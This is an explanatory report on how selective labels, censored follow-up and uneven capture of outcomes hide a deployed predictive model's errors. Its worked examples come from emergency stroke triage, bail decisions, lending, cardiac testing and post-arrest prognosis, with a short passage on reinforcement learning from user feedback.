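# When a deployed AI model never learns of its errors: selective labels and censored feedback

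## How a deployed model learns from recorded outcomes

Selective labels and censored feedback keep a predictive model's mistakes out of the data that people use to check and retrain it. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined whether anyone could observe the outcome. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Feedback is censored when observation stops before the outcome is known, because the follow-up period ended or the person went elsewhere. Both problems become more serious once a model is in use, since the operator may update the model on the results of its own past decisions.

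An emergency department might run a model on every patient who comes in dizzy. Most dizziness has a harmless cause, but some of it comes from a stroke. The model judges one patient safe to go home, and the doctor agrees. Two days later the patient has a stroke and is treated at a different hospital. The first hospital's record shows only an uneventful discharge, so when that hospital next retrains its model, it includes this patient as an example of a correct decision.

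If the ambulance had driven to the first hospital instead, the same patient would have been recorded as an example of a mistake. When does learning from outcomes correct a model's errors rather than confirm them?

The timing in this invented case is ordinary. *Diagnostic spectrum of unplanned acute hospital admissions within 30 days* (2026), a province-wide study of older adults who went to an emergency department with vertigo, counted 74 stroke admissions. Half came at the visit, 29 came one to seven days after the patient had gone home, and 8 came later. The doctor who sent the patient home may well never hear of the later admission. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, note that physicians do not always know of their own errors, and that every attempt to count those errors is limited because some go undetected.

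### From prediction to decision

A model of this kind uses a patient's hospital records, such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses, to estimate the probability of stroke. To act on this estimate, the hospital needs a decision threshold. The model "flags" patients at or above the threshold, who then get a scan, and patients below it go home.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for choosing the more extensive operation is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. At 5%, the limit rises to nineteen.

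A patient who has the disease but scores below the threshold is a false negative, or a miss. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs. If it gives 1,000 patients a 2% risk each, about 20 of them should turn out to have the disease. A model can be good at ranking patients by risk and still be badly calibrated. Calculating any of these measures requires knowing who had the disease.

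Some information is lost before any harm to the patient occurs. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) draw a causal diagram of decisions that people make with a model's help, and separate the data the model receives from what only the human can see. For example, a doctor might see how a dizzy patient walks to the door, but if nobody writes it down, retraining can't recover it. Applying a threshold also discards information, because a patient with a 0.1% risk and a patient just under the cut-off are both recorded as "discharged home". Unless the hospital stores the score and whether the doctor overrode it, nobody can later tell a confident error from a close call.

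### What happened and what the hospital knows

Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the outcome people care about and Y for its stand-in in the data. In this report, Y* = 1 means that a failure or disease occurred, and Y = 1 means that the operator's own data record one. The patient across town has Y* = 1 and Y = 0.

The decision can change Y* itself, which causes problems even when every outcome is recorded correctly. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model estimates that certain transplant patients with severe lung failure have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients therefore go without it and die, and after retraining the model puts their chance at zero. The records include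 every death, but not how many of these patients would have survived with ECMO.

A good decision can distort the evidence in the other direction. If a warning of septic shock leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the treatment prevents the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) simulated this with a published model for health records. In the simulation, some of the patients the model flagged received extra treatment, which averted some of their bad outcomes. The more often treatment followed a flag, and the better it worked, the worse the model scored, although its predictions had not changed.

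Then there is the plain matter of whether the outcome reaches the file. Call the probability that a failure which occurred gets into the operator's records the capture rate, c. Two recent models show how a hospital's own walls can limit it:

- Sun (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Model for 30-Day Emergency Department Revisits*, used the records of 36,230 adults at one South Korean hospital. The outcome was an unplanned return to the same emergency department within 30 days, and 2.2% of patients had one. Sun acknowledges that the true rate may be higher, because the data contain no visits to other hospitals.
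- Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models*, used one Shanghai hospital's emergency records. Patients who came back within 72 hours got a 1. Patients who did not come back within seven days, 119,075 of them, got a 0.

Both labels work for predicting how many patients will return to the same hospital, but a 0 doesn't mean the patient was all right. A patient who recovered at home and one in a stroke ward at another hospital both get a 0. Telling them apart requires joining records from different institutions, which is called outcome linkage. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) linked emergency visits to later admissions in nine US states.

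Even within one hospital, Y depends on what staff look for and how they code it. *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 21 studies of dizzy emergency patients and found stroke in 5.5% of them. The figure was 2.4% in the four studies that relied on discharge codes or summaries alone, and 24% in the two where every patient had an MRI scan. Those two studies had only 210 patients in total and may have enrolled sicker people, so the tenfold gap doesn't measure how many strokes go unrecorded. Still, Lin and colleagues found that the method of diagnosis was one of the main reasons the studies disagreed, and a hospital that trains a model on discharge codes is using the method that gave the low figure.

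### From the file to a training label

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as whether a patient had a stroke. For past patients, somebody has to write a rule that turns each file into a 1 or a 0, and the usual rule gives a 0 to any patient with no recorded failure. This rule treats an unknown outcome as a "no", so it adds a claim that was not in the file, that the patient across town was well.

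The length of follow-up also affects the labels. In the vertigo study, 37 patients were admitted for stroke only after they had gone home. A rule that closed each case after seven days would have labelled 8 of them as stroke-free, even with every hospital in the province reporting.

Outcome-based retraining means updating the model on these labels. The lightest form, recalibration, adjusts the probabilities to fit recent outcomes and may leave the ranking of patients unchanged. Heavier forms re-estimate the weight given to each piece of patient data, or add new data. Such updating is uncommon in medicine. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) found published accounts of 56 prognostic models in clinical use, and developers had updated only 13% of them. *AEGIS* (2026) counts over 1,500 AI devices with clearance or authorization from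 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by June 2026, and describes such devices as generally locked once on the market.

That is starting to loosen. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans under which a manufacturer gets approval in advance for specified changes. Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has already been retrained under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on test patients who were not in its training data. This requirement guards against a bad update, but it is only as reliable as the test labels. If strokes are missing from a set of records, they will also be missing from a test set drawn from those records.

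The decision to retrain often depends on recorded outcomes too. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) lists the usual triggers: enough new data, a detected shift in the data, a drop in measured performance, or a weekly or monthly schedule. Sun proposes recalibrating the revisit model if the observed revisit rate moves by more than one percentage point, or if the AUROC falls below 0.85. (The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not.) Suppose that three in ten returning patients always go to another hospital. The observed rate is then too low by the same proportion every month, so the error does not set off the first trigger. If a new emergency department opens nearby, the observed rate may drop enough to set off that trigger, and recalibration will then lower the model's predicted risks even though patients are no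 less likely to return.

### Reward

Developers of language models often lack outcomes as definite as a diagnosis to train on, so they use reinforcement learning. The model acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. When the rewards come from interactions with real users, this is called reinforcement learning from deployment.

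*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. In each cycle, which took about five hours, Cursor collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people using the current version, converted their responses into rewards, adjusted the model, tested it and released it. The company judged the results by how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code and how often the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Signals like these are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the developer treats as a judgement of the output.

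The path is the same as the hospital's, but much faster. Y* is whether the code works, and Y is the user's visible response to it. The emergency department could in principle wait 30 days before settling on a label, but a five-hour cycle is too short to record a bug that appears a week later.

### Ten thousand dizzy patients

In a hypothetical example, an emergency department sees 10,000 dizzy patients, 200 of whom are having a stroke. The model flags 1,000 patients, including 120 with a stroke, and the hospital scans all 1,000 immediately. It sends the other 9,000 home, including 80 with a stroke. All 80 are later admitted to a hospital, 56 to the same one and 24 elsewhere.

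| | Patients | Having a stroke (Y* = 1) | Stroke in the hospital's own file (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and scanned | 1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Sent home | 9,000 | 80 | 56 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 176 |

The model's true sensitivity is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Its specificity is 8,920 out of 9,800, or 91%. It raises about seven false alarms for each stroke it catches, and roughly one in 113 of the people it sends home is having a stroke.

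The capture rate is 100% for flagged patients, because they are scanned on the spot, and 70% (56 out of 80) for missed patients. The hospital's records therefore include every stroke the model caught but not every stroke it missed, which makes the model look better than it is.

The assumed stroke rate of 2% is low, close to what Lin and colleagues found in studies that used discharge codes. The model's assumed miss rate of 40% is not unrealistic compared with human performance. *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke* (Seetge and Tarnutzer, 2026) cites a population-based study of dizzy patients over 44 in which the initial diagnosis was wrong for 35% of strokes and similar events.

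The example makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the scan finds every stroke in a flagged patient. Seetge and Tarnutzer report that early MRI misses about one in five strokes in the part of the brain where dizziness tends to originate. The second is that every missed patient eventually reaches some hospital, so each of the 80 strokes has a record somewhere. The split between 56 and 24 is only an assumption.

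On the day of the visit, the 56 and the 24 can have the same age, blood pressure and model score. Retraining on the 56 raises the estimated risk for patients like them, and retraining on the 24 lowers it. If the 24 are a random subset of the missed patients, the correction is weaker than it should be but still in the right direction. If they all live on the far side of town and the model has patients' addresses, it can wrongly learn that dizzy patients from that area do not have strokes.

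## Outcomes that a decision keeps anyone from observing

Each of the 80 missed strokes in that example left a record at some hospital, but some decisions leave no outcome to record. In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) note in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that, by law, this decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The court learns whether a released defendant comes back, but if the judge orders detention, nobody will ever know whether that person would have come back.

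Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. They wanted to know whether a model could make better decisions than judges, but missing outcomes make this hard to test. If the model would release a defendant whom the judge detained, the court has no record that could show whether the model was right, because the defendant was never released.

Estimates of a policy's benefits can depend heavily on outcomes that no one observed. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy in which an algorithm chose which defendants to release. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in jailing rates, or cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime. Both figures depend on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers had to infer, partly from courts' near-random assignment of cases to judges.

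The judge's decision can also change the outcome, as early treatment for septic shock can. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists supervision among the conditions a judge may attach to release. Someone who returned to court under supervision might not have returned without it.

### What the file contains and what it leaves out

Let S = 1 if the decision allows somebody to observe the outcome, and S = 0 if it does not. Let X stand for the features in the file, such as age and previous arrests. As before, Y* = 1 means a failure, which here is not returning to court. For defendants with a given file x, the true risk is a weighted average:

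P(Y* = 1 | x) = P(Y* = 1 | x, S = 1) · P(S = 1 | x) + P(Y* = 1 | x, S = 0) · P(S = 0 | x)

Court records can supply three of the four terms on the right, but not P(Y* = 1 | x, S = 0), the risk among the people the judge detained.

The uncertainty grows with the share of people whose outcomes are unobserved. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) points out that, without further assumptions, the untested patients in a medical dataset could all have the disease or all be free of it. The paper studies 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women received a breast cancer diagnosis. From these figures alone, the cancer rate for the whole group could be anywhere between 1.5% and 50.5%. The upper figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires knowledge from outside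 the dataset.

The missing term does little harm if the decision depended only on the file. If judges considered only age and previous arrests, they would release safer people on average, so the failure rate among released defendants would be lower than the rate for all defendants. But released and detained defendants with the same file would be alike, so a model that used the file could apply what it learned from the released defendants to the detained ones. This fails only for files with which judges never release anyone, because the model then has no examples to learn from.

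The problem is much worse if the judge also used information that nobody recorded, as a doctor does when watching a dizzy patient walk to the door. Balachandar and colleagues call such information "unobservables".

Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. Family members come to the hearing for 100 of them. The judge releases 90 of these, and 10% of the group would skip trial if released. Nobody comes for the other 100. The judge releases 30 of these, and 40% of the group would skip trial if released. The court sees 120 released defendants, of whom 21 (17.5%) skip trial. Of the 80 in jail, 29 (36%) would have skipped. The true risk for this file is 25%. A model trained on the released defendants will give everyone with this file a risk of 17.5%, and more data of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without moving it closer to 25%.

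The model's estimate is correct for the people the judge chose to release. It goes wrong when somebody uses it to choose.

### Which errors stay visible

D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that made very small loans. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes running a model on applications that human loan officers had already decided. When the model would have refused an applicant whom an officer had approved, its decision was easy to check because the repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted. But when the model would have approved an applicant whom an officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment data.

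Once such a model makes the decisions, the lender still learns which of the loans it approved went bad, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. D'Amour notes that the visible errors mostly lose the lender money, while the hidden ones mostly harm the applicant.

In the emergency department, a flag leads to a scan, which shows whether the flag was a false alarm. If only a scan can reveal a stroke, the strokes the model misses stay hidden. In lending, the hidden errors are instead the rejected applicants who would have repaid. In both settings the operator learns only about the people it lent to or scanned, so the kind of error that stays hidden depends on the action.

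### The older medical version

Medical statisticians knew about this problem decades before anyone used the phrase "selective labels". Researchers evaluate a new test by comparing it with a definitive one, called the reference standard. The definitive test may be expensive or invasive, so doctors often give it only to patients who already look ill. Begg and Greenes analysed the resulting error, now known as verification bias, in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (1983).

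The exercise electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity during exertion, is a classic case. Green explains in *The effect of validation group bias on screening tests* that researchers usually measured its accuracy against coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Doctors usually performed angiography only on selected patients with symptoms. If these patients are more likely to test positive on the exercise ECG than equally diseased patients without symptoms, the published accuracy will not hold for the general population the test is meant to screen.

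The dizzy patients show how large the error can get. As before, the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients and catches 120 of 200 strokes. This time, suppose that only a scan can reveal a stroke. The hospital scans everyone the model flagged and a random tenth of the other 9,000. An evaluation that uses only scanned patients looks like this:

| | Stroke | No stroke | Scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
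| Not flagged | 8 | 892 | 900 |

Sensitivity appears to be 94% (120 of 128) but is really 60%. Specificity appears to be 50% (892 of 1,772) but is really 91%. The hospital scanned every patient whose stroke the model caught but only a tenth of those whose stroke it missed, so most of the misses are left out of the calculation.

The stroke rates among scanned patients, 12% for those flagged and 0.9% for those unflagged, are the same as in the full population. Scanning depended only on the flag, which is in the data, so the scanned patients in each group are representative of that group. In practice, doctors scan the unflagged patients who worry them, not a random tenth. If their 900 scans found 30 of the 80 missed strokes, the apparent sensitivity would fall to 80%, which is closer to the truth, but the apparent stroke rate among unflagged patients would rise to 3.3%, almost four times the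 true rate.

A hospital might also keep all 10,000 patients in the evaluation and count anyone without a scan as stroke-free. With the random tenth, this brings specificity back to 91% and leaves sensitivity at 94%. The dataset then has no gaps, and the model appears excellent on both measures.

### Counting the untested as healthy

Researchers in medical machine learning commonly count untested patients as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) report in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many models of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and of hospital-acquired infections are trained this way, with labels taken from laboratory tests. Researchers do this because having doctors review every chart costs too much, and a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction of patients who get tested.

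What does such a model learn? Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the recorded label as the true one multiplied by the testing indicator. In the notation used here, Y = Y* × S, assuming that the test itself makes no mistakes. It follows that

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y* = 1 | x, S = 1) · P(S = 1 | x)

The model estimates the risk of disease among tested patients multiplied by the chance of getting tested, so its predictions partly reflect doctors' testing habits.

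Chang and colleagues focus mainly on differences in testing rates between groups of patients, which they call disparate censorship. They cite lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and biases in the cardiac evaluation of women. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Doctors test a random 80% of group A and a random 40% of group B. The records show 80 cases in A and 40 in B, so the capture rate is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. A model that can tell the groups apart will estimate the risk at 8% for A and 4% for B. If doctors then use those estimates to decide whom to test, group B gets even fewer tests.

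A group at higher risk ought to get more tests, so unequal testing rates are not always a problem. Chang and colleagues therefore define undertesting as a lower chance of getting a test at the same level of risk. Equal testing rates can hide undertesting. If one group is at much higher risk but doctors test both groups equally often, some of its patients are less likely to get a test than patients at the same risk in the other group.

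The effect of undertesting depends on how the groups differ. Chang and colleagues proved that if two groups have the same distribution of features and the same relation between features and disease, undertesting creates no gap in how well the model ranks patients in each group, because the model cannot tell the groups apart and treats them identically. They consider this case unlikely in practice, because other features can act as proxies for group membership even when the model isn't given it. They also found that when one group is at higher risk, undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap under fairly strong assumptions, such as that the features perfectly determine who has the disease.

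A model can show no gap between groups and still be wrong about both. In the invented example, a model that could not distinguish A from B would put everyone's risk at 6%. It would treat both groups equally but understate their risk by four percentage points, and a measure based on ranking wouldn't detect the error.

### When the ranking turns upside down

The errors described so far make a model's predictions too optimistic or make its performance look better than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes a worse error, in which the model gives safer patients higher scores.

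The study concerned acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. An ECG is central to the initial diagnosis, but some forms of the disease do not show up on it. To confirm the diagnosis, a doctor must perform catheterization, which involves threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Doctors decide whom to catheterize based partly on the ECG and partly on symptoms and blood tests, which an ECG model does not receive.

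In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot detect. Doctors catheterize 40 of these 50 because of severe pain or a worrying blood test, along with 40 of the 950 healthy patients, so half of those catheterized have the disease. Of another 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG, 300 have the disease. Doctors catheterize 90% of this group regardless of their other findings, and 30% of those catheterized have the disease. A model trained on the catheterized patients will therefore assign a higher risk to a normal ECG than to an abnormal one. Among the patients doctors did not catheterize, however, about 1% of those with a normal ECG have the disease, compared with 30% of those with an abnormal one.

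Schubert and colleagues first tested this in a simulation where the ECG could not detect 70% of the disease cases. They shifted in steps from testing patients at random to choosing them by clinical signs. About 60% of the way through this shift, the AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5, the score for guessing, and it reached 0.38 at the end. Reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs made no difference, because the selection bias did not come from the ECG.

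They then used records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. In 2,437 visits the patient had catheterization within ten days, and in 65,854 the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. The researchers took three models that other teams had pre-trained on ECG recordings and trained them further on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models did well in that group, with AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers checked whether they had a major adverse cardiovascular event (serious heart trouble or death) within 30 days. On that measure, all three models ranked the untested patients worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.381 and 0.478.

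This comparison changes two things at once, the patients and the outcome. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that the 30-day events are an imperfect proxy, since a missed case need not lead to an event and an event can have another cause. Their second experiment helps to separate the two. Using 17,958 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, where every patient in the dataset had an angiography, they trained a separate model for each form of the disease and tested all of them on the emergency department's patients. These are the AUROCs:

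| What the model learned to predict | Stent or bypass, catheterized patients | 30-day events, catheterized patients | 30-day events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
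| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Someone who chose among these models by their results on stents and bypasses would pick the last one, which is close to useless for untested patients. The heart attack models do better among untested patients than among catheterized ones. In the table, most of the last model's fall, from 0.687 to 0.573, came when the outcome changed but the patients stayed the same.

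Selection may not be the only cause of the unstable angina result. Heart attacks made up about 15% of the Chongqing training ECGs and unstable angina about 35%. If few patients had both labels, nearly a quarter of the "no unstable angina" examples were heart attacks. A model trained to separate unstable angina from those examples would learn to give typical heart attack ECGs a low score, so it would rank people in danger as safe even without selective testing. The actual model also ranked catheterized patients in the wrong order. The simulation shows that selection can reverse a ranking. The hospital data are consistent with that explanation but don't prove that selection caused the whole effect.

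### When treatment stops before the answer

A test would have revealed the missing label in the ECG study, but there may be no such test after a cardiac arrest. Many patients who survive the arrest stay in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies. The death is recorded accurately, but the record can't show whether the patient would have woken up, which is what a prognostic model is supposed to predict. The records of the hypothetical transplant patients who went without ECMO had the same gap.

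Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, measured the size of this gap at one US medical center. They examined 2,497 adults who were unresponsive after resuscitation between 2010 and 2022. For 1,068 of them the outcome was clear: 726 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive, and 342 did not recover. For the other 1,429, more than half, nobody could know. In 867 cases, death followed the withdrawal of life support. In the remaining 562, organ failure or another cardiac arrest cut the recovery short. (Strictly speaking, only the 867 are selective labels, because in the other cases an event rather than a decision removed the outcome.)

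The recovery rate could be anywhere from 29% to 86%. It is 29% if none of the patients with unclear outcomes could have recovered, and 86% if all of them would have. Among patients with a clear outcome, it is 68%. Shen and colleagues note that researchers have often assumed that none of the unclear cases could have recovered, and that the resulting models largely learn when doctors used to give up.

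In an earlier research project, experts reviewed each unclear case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. Each case received three to five reviews. Every expert put the chance at 1% or less for 518 patients and above 1% for 225. For the other 686, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was above 1%. Small differences near that threshold can influence whether life support continues.

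Shen and colleagues then compared models that handled the unclear cases in different ways. A neural network trained only on clear cases had an AUROC of 0.882 on those cases. On the unclear ones, its predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, usually because they were far more optimistic. Another version, which the researchers pushed strongly toward the experts' estimates, had an AUROC of 0.884, and its predictions differed from the experts' average by only 5 points. Comparing only the AUROCs would not reveal this difference.

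The second model's agreement came with less accurate predictions on clear cases. Its Brier score on those cases, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, rose from 0.116 to 0.407. Lower is better, and giving every patient a 50% chance would score 0.25. The model had become so pessimistic that it gave low chances of recovery to patients who did recover.

Agreement with the experts also doesn't establish accuracy, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The experts trained in a profession that withdraws life support from patients like these, so they too have rarely seen what happens when treatment continues. If doctors in general are too pessimistic about some kind of patient, the experts may well share the mistake, and this dataset cannot reveal it.

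### A loan, a test and a patient who went elsewhere

A refused loan fits the definition exactly. D'Amour describes the outcome as what would have happened had the lender said yes. For a refused applicant this never happened, so nobody's records contain the repayment history. The applicant might borrow from someone else and repay, which is useful evidence, but that loan may have a different size and interest rate. The lender can only learn about such people by lending to some of them.

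An untested patient also fits, but here the doctor's decision doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease, and a test that day would have shown whether they did. The disease may also be discovered later if it gets worse, so S = 0 describes the case at one moment and can change.

The dizzy patient who went home and had a stroke diagnosed across town is not an example of this problem, because sending the patient home did not keep everyone from observing the stroke. The patient was untested on the day of the visit, but two days later a doctor at the second hospital diagnosed the stroke and recorded it. The first hospital has no record of the stroke only because nobody sent it the diagnosis.

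The difference also affects whether the operator knows which outcomes it is missing. A lender has a list of the people it refused, and a hospital can look up who had a scan, so both can mark the missing outcomes as unknown, though they often don't. The first hospital has no list of the discharged patients who later went elsewhere for care, so it cannot tell which of its apparently uneventful discharges to doubt.

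## Failures recorded as successes

The first hospital cannot tell which discharged patients' outcomes are in doubt, so it cannot mark the outcome of the stroke patient across town as unknown. The usual labelling rule gives that patient a 0, and the model trains on a failure as if it were a success.

A missing label makes the dataset smaller and perhaps less representative, while a false 0 stays in the dataset and pulls down the estimated risk for every similar patient. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which only some positive cases are labelled, so an unlabelled case may be positive or negative. Bekker and Davis describe treating all unlabelled cases as negative as the simplest and most naive assumption. It is popular anyway because standard training methods then work without changes.

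A default label can also record successes as failures. *Bayesian Counterfactual Prediction Models for HIV Care Retention* (Oganisian, Hogan and colleagues, 2024) studies whether patients at HIV clinics in western Kenya return for their next appointment. Some patients transfer elsewhere before the deadline, and the first clinic never learns whether they kept up their visits. Researchers often count these patients as not having returned, which makes retention look worse than it is. By contrast, the hospital's default makes its model look better than it is, so staff have less reason to question it.

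### Recorded risk is true risk times capture

Let C = 1 if a failure that occurred reaches the operator's records, and C = 0 if it does not. Then

Y = Y* × C

The patient across town has Y* = 1 and C = 0, so Y = 0. A patient who stayed well has Y = 0 whatever C is.

A recorded failure can be a real one that somebody captured or a false entry about a patient who was fine. For patients with file x, this gives

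P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y* = 1 | x) · P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, x) + P(Y* = 0 | x) · P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, x)

If there are no false entries, the second product is zero. Writing p(x) for the true risk and c(x) for the capture rate among patients with that file leaves

P(Y = 1 | x) = p(x) · c(x)

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, use the same derivation. They cite an estimate that only about 25% of intimate partner violence cases get a diagnosis. At that rate, a model trained on diagnoses would estimate a true risk of 4% as 1%.

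Real records do contain false entries, such as a migraine that a doctor coded as a stroke. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, make the matching assumption that the police never arrest anyone for an offence that did not happen. They call it implausible but adopt it to keep the mathematics simple.

The capture rate covers every step from the failure to its entry in the data. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that doctors may test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results, so a label can also be lost after the test. A missed stroke gets into the first hospital's data only if the patient comes back there, a doctor recognises the stroke and somebody codes it. If those steps succeed 70%, 90% and 90% of the time, the capture rate is 57%.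 The earlier formula, Y = Y* × S, is the special case in which a failure can go unrecorded only because no test was done.

A recorded risk of 2% could mean a true risk of 2% with full capture or 4% with half the failures lost. (The section on statistical corrections covers what it takes to tell these apart.)

### Late, unobservable and mistyped outcomes

Waiting longer corrects the false 0s caused by closing cases too early, but not those that occur because the diagnosis is in another hospital's records.

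Follow-up that ends early is easier to handle when the operator knows that it ended. *A Naive Bayes machine learning approach to risk prediction* (Wolfson, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2014) estimated the risk of a cardiovascular event using records from a US healthcare system whose members joined and left over time. If a member left after three years without an event, the five-year outcome is unknown. Discarding such people can bias the estimates, so the paper's method uses the three years and treats the other two as unknown. It needs the date on which each member left, and it assumes that leaving is unrelated to the risk of an event. The emergency department has no such date, so its file looks the same as if it had followed the patient for the full 30 days.

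Linking outcome records could correct the 0 for the stroke across town to a 1, but it can't supply an outcome for a detained defendant, because no record of one exists.

Random label noise distorts risk estimates but keeps patients in the same order. If clerks mistype 1% of labels at random, in both directions, a true risk of 2% looks like 3% and a true risk of 10% looks like 10.8%, so the riskier patient still scores higher. When failures are lost, the errors go only one way, from failure to success. They may also be more common for some patients than for others, which can change the order.

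### When the riskier group looks safer

If the capture rate is the same for everyone, the model underestimates every risk by the same proportion and, as Bekker and Davis note, the ranking of patients doesn't change. A hospital that scans the 1,000 highest-scoring patients will therefore pick the same people it would have picked with accurate scores. But if the capture rate is 70%, a hospital that scans everyone with a score of at least 2% will send home patients whose true risk is as high as 2.8%.

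A capture rate that varies can reverse the ranking. Take 1,000 patients from each side of town:

| | True risk | Failures | Capture rate | Recorded failures | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side | 4% | 40 | 50% | 20 | 2.0% |
| Near side | 3% | 30 | 90% | 27 | 2.7% |

A model trained on these records will rate the far side as safer. The true risk there is a third higher, so the ranking reverses whenever the far side's capture rate is less than three quarters of the near side's, and here it is 56%.

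Extra information about patients can cause the reversal. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that a model trained on a stand-in for the true outcome should leave out a feature if, given the other features, a higher value predicts more of the stand-in but less of the true outcome, or the other way round. The patient's address is such a feature in the example. Without the address or anything else to tell the groups apart, the model would predict 2.35% for everyone. That is too low for both groups, but the model would no longer rank them in the wrong order.

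Uneven recording of failures does not always affect the ranking. If people at higher risk also have more obvious symptoms, their failures are more likely to be recorded, and the ranking stays the same. Uneven recording can distort the ranking when the failures of people at higher risk are less likely to be recorded. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, found signs of this pattern among 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research programme that links surveys to health records. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it reported 14 of the 15 most common conditions at higher rates, after adjustment for age, and their records were less complete. Among participants who said they had high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled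 to afford it, compared with 41% of the others.

Those figures imply capture rates of 53% and 59%. This gap is much smaller than the one in the invented example, and it would reverse the order only where the true risks are within about 11% of each other. The figures rely on patients' self-reports and on records from participating clinics only.

### Misses that improve the score

For the 10,000 dizzy patients, the hospital's file contains all 120 strokes the model caught but only 56 of the 80 it missed. Measured from the file, sensitivity is 120 out of 176, or 68%, when it is really 60%. The worse the hospital is at finding out about missed strokes, the better the model looks:

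| Share of missed strokes on file | All strokes on file | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 60% |
| 70% | 176 | 68% |
| 50% | 160 | 75% |
| 25% | 140 | 86% |
| 0% | 120 | 100% |

The hospital can't detect the problem from the other measures. Whether one uses its records or the true outcomes, specificity is 91% and 12% of flagged patients have a stroke. Among patients sent home, the true stroke rate is one in 113 and the recorded rate is one in 161, but the hospital sees only the recorded rate.

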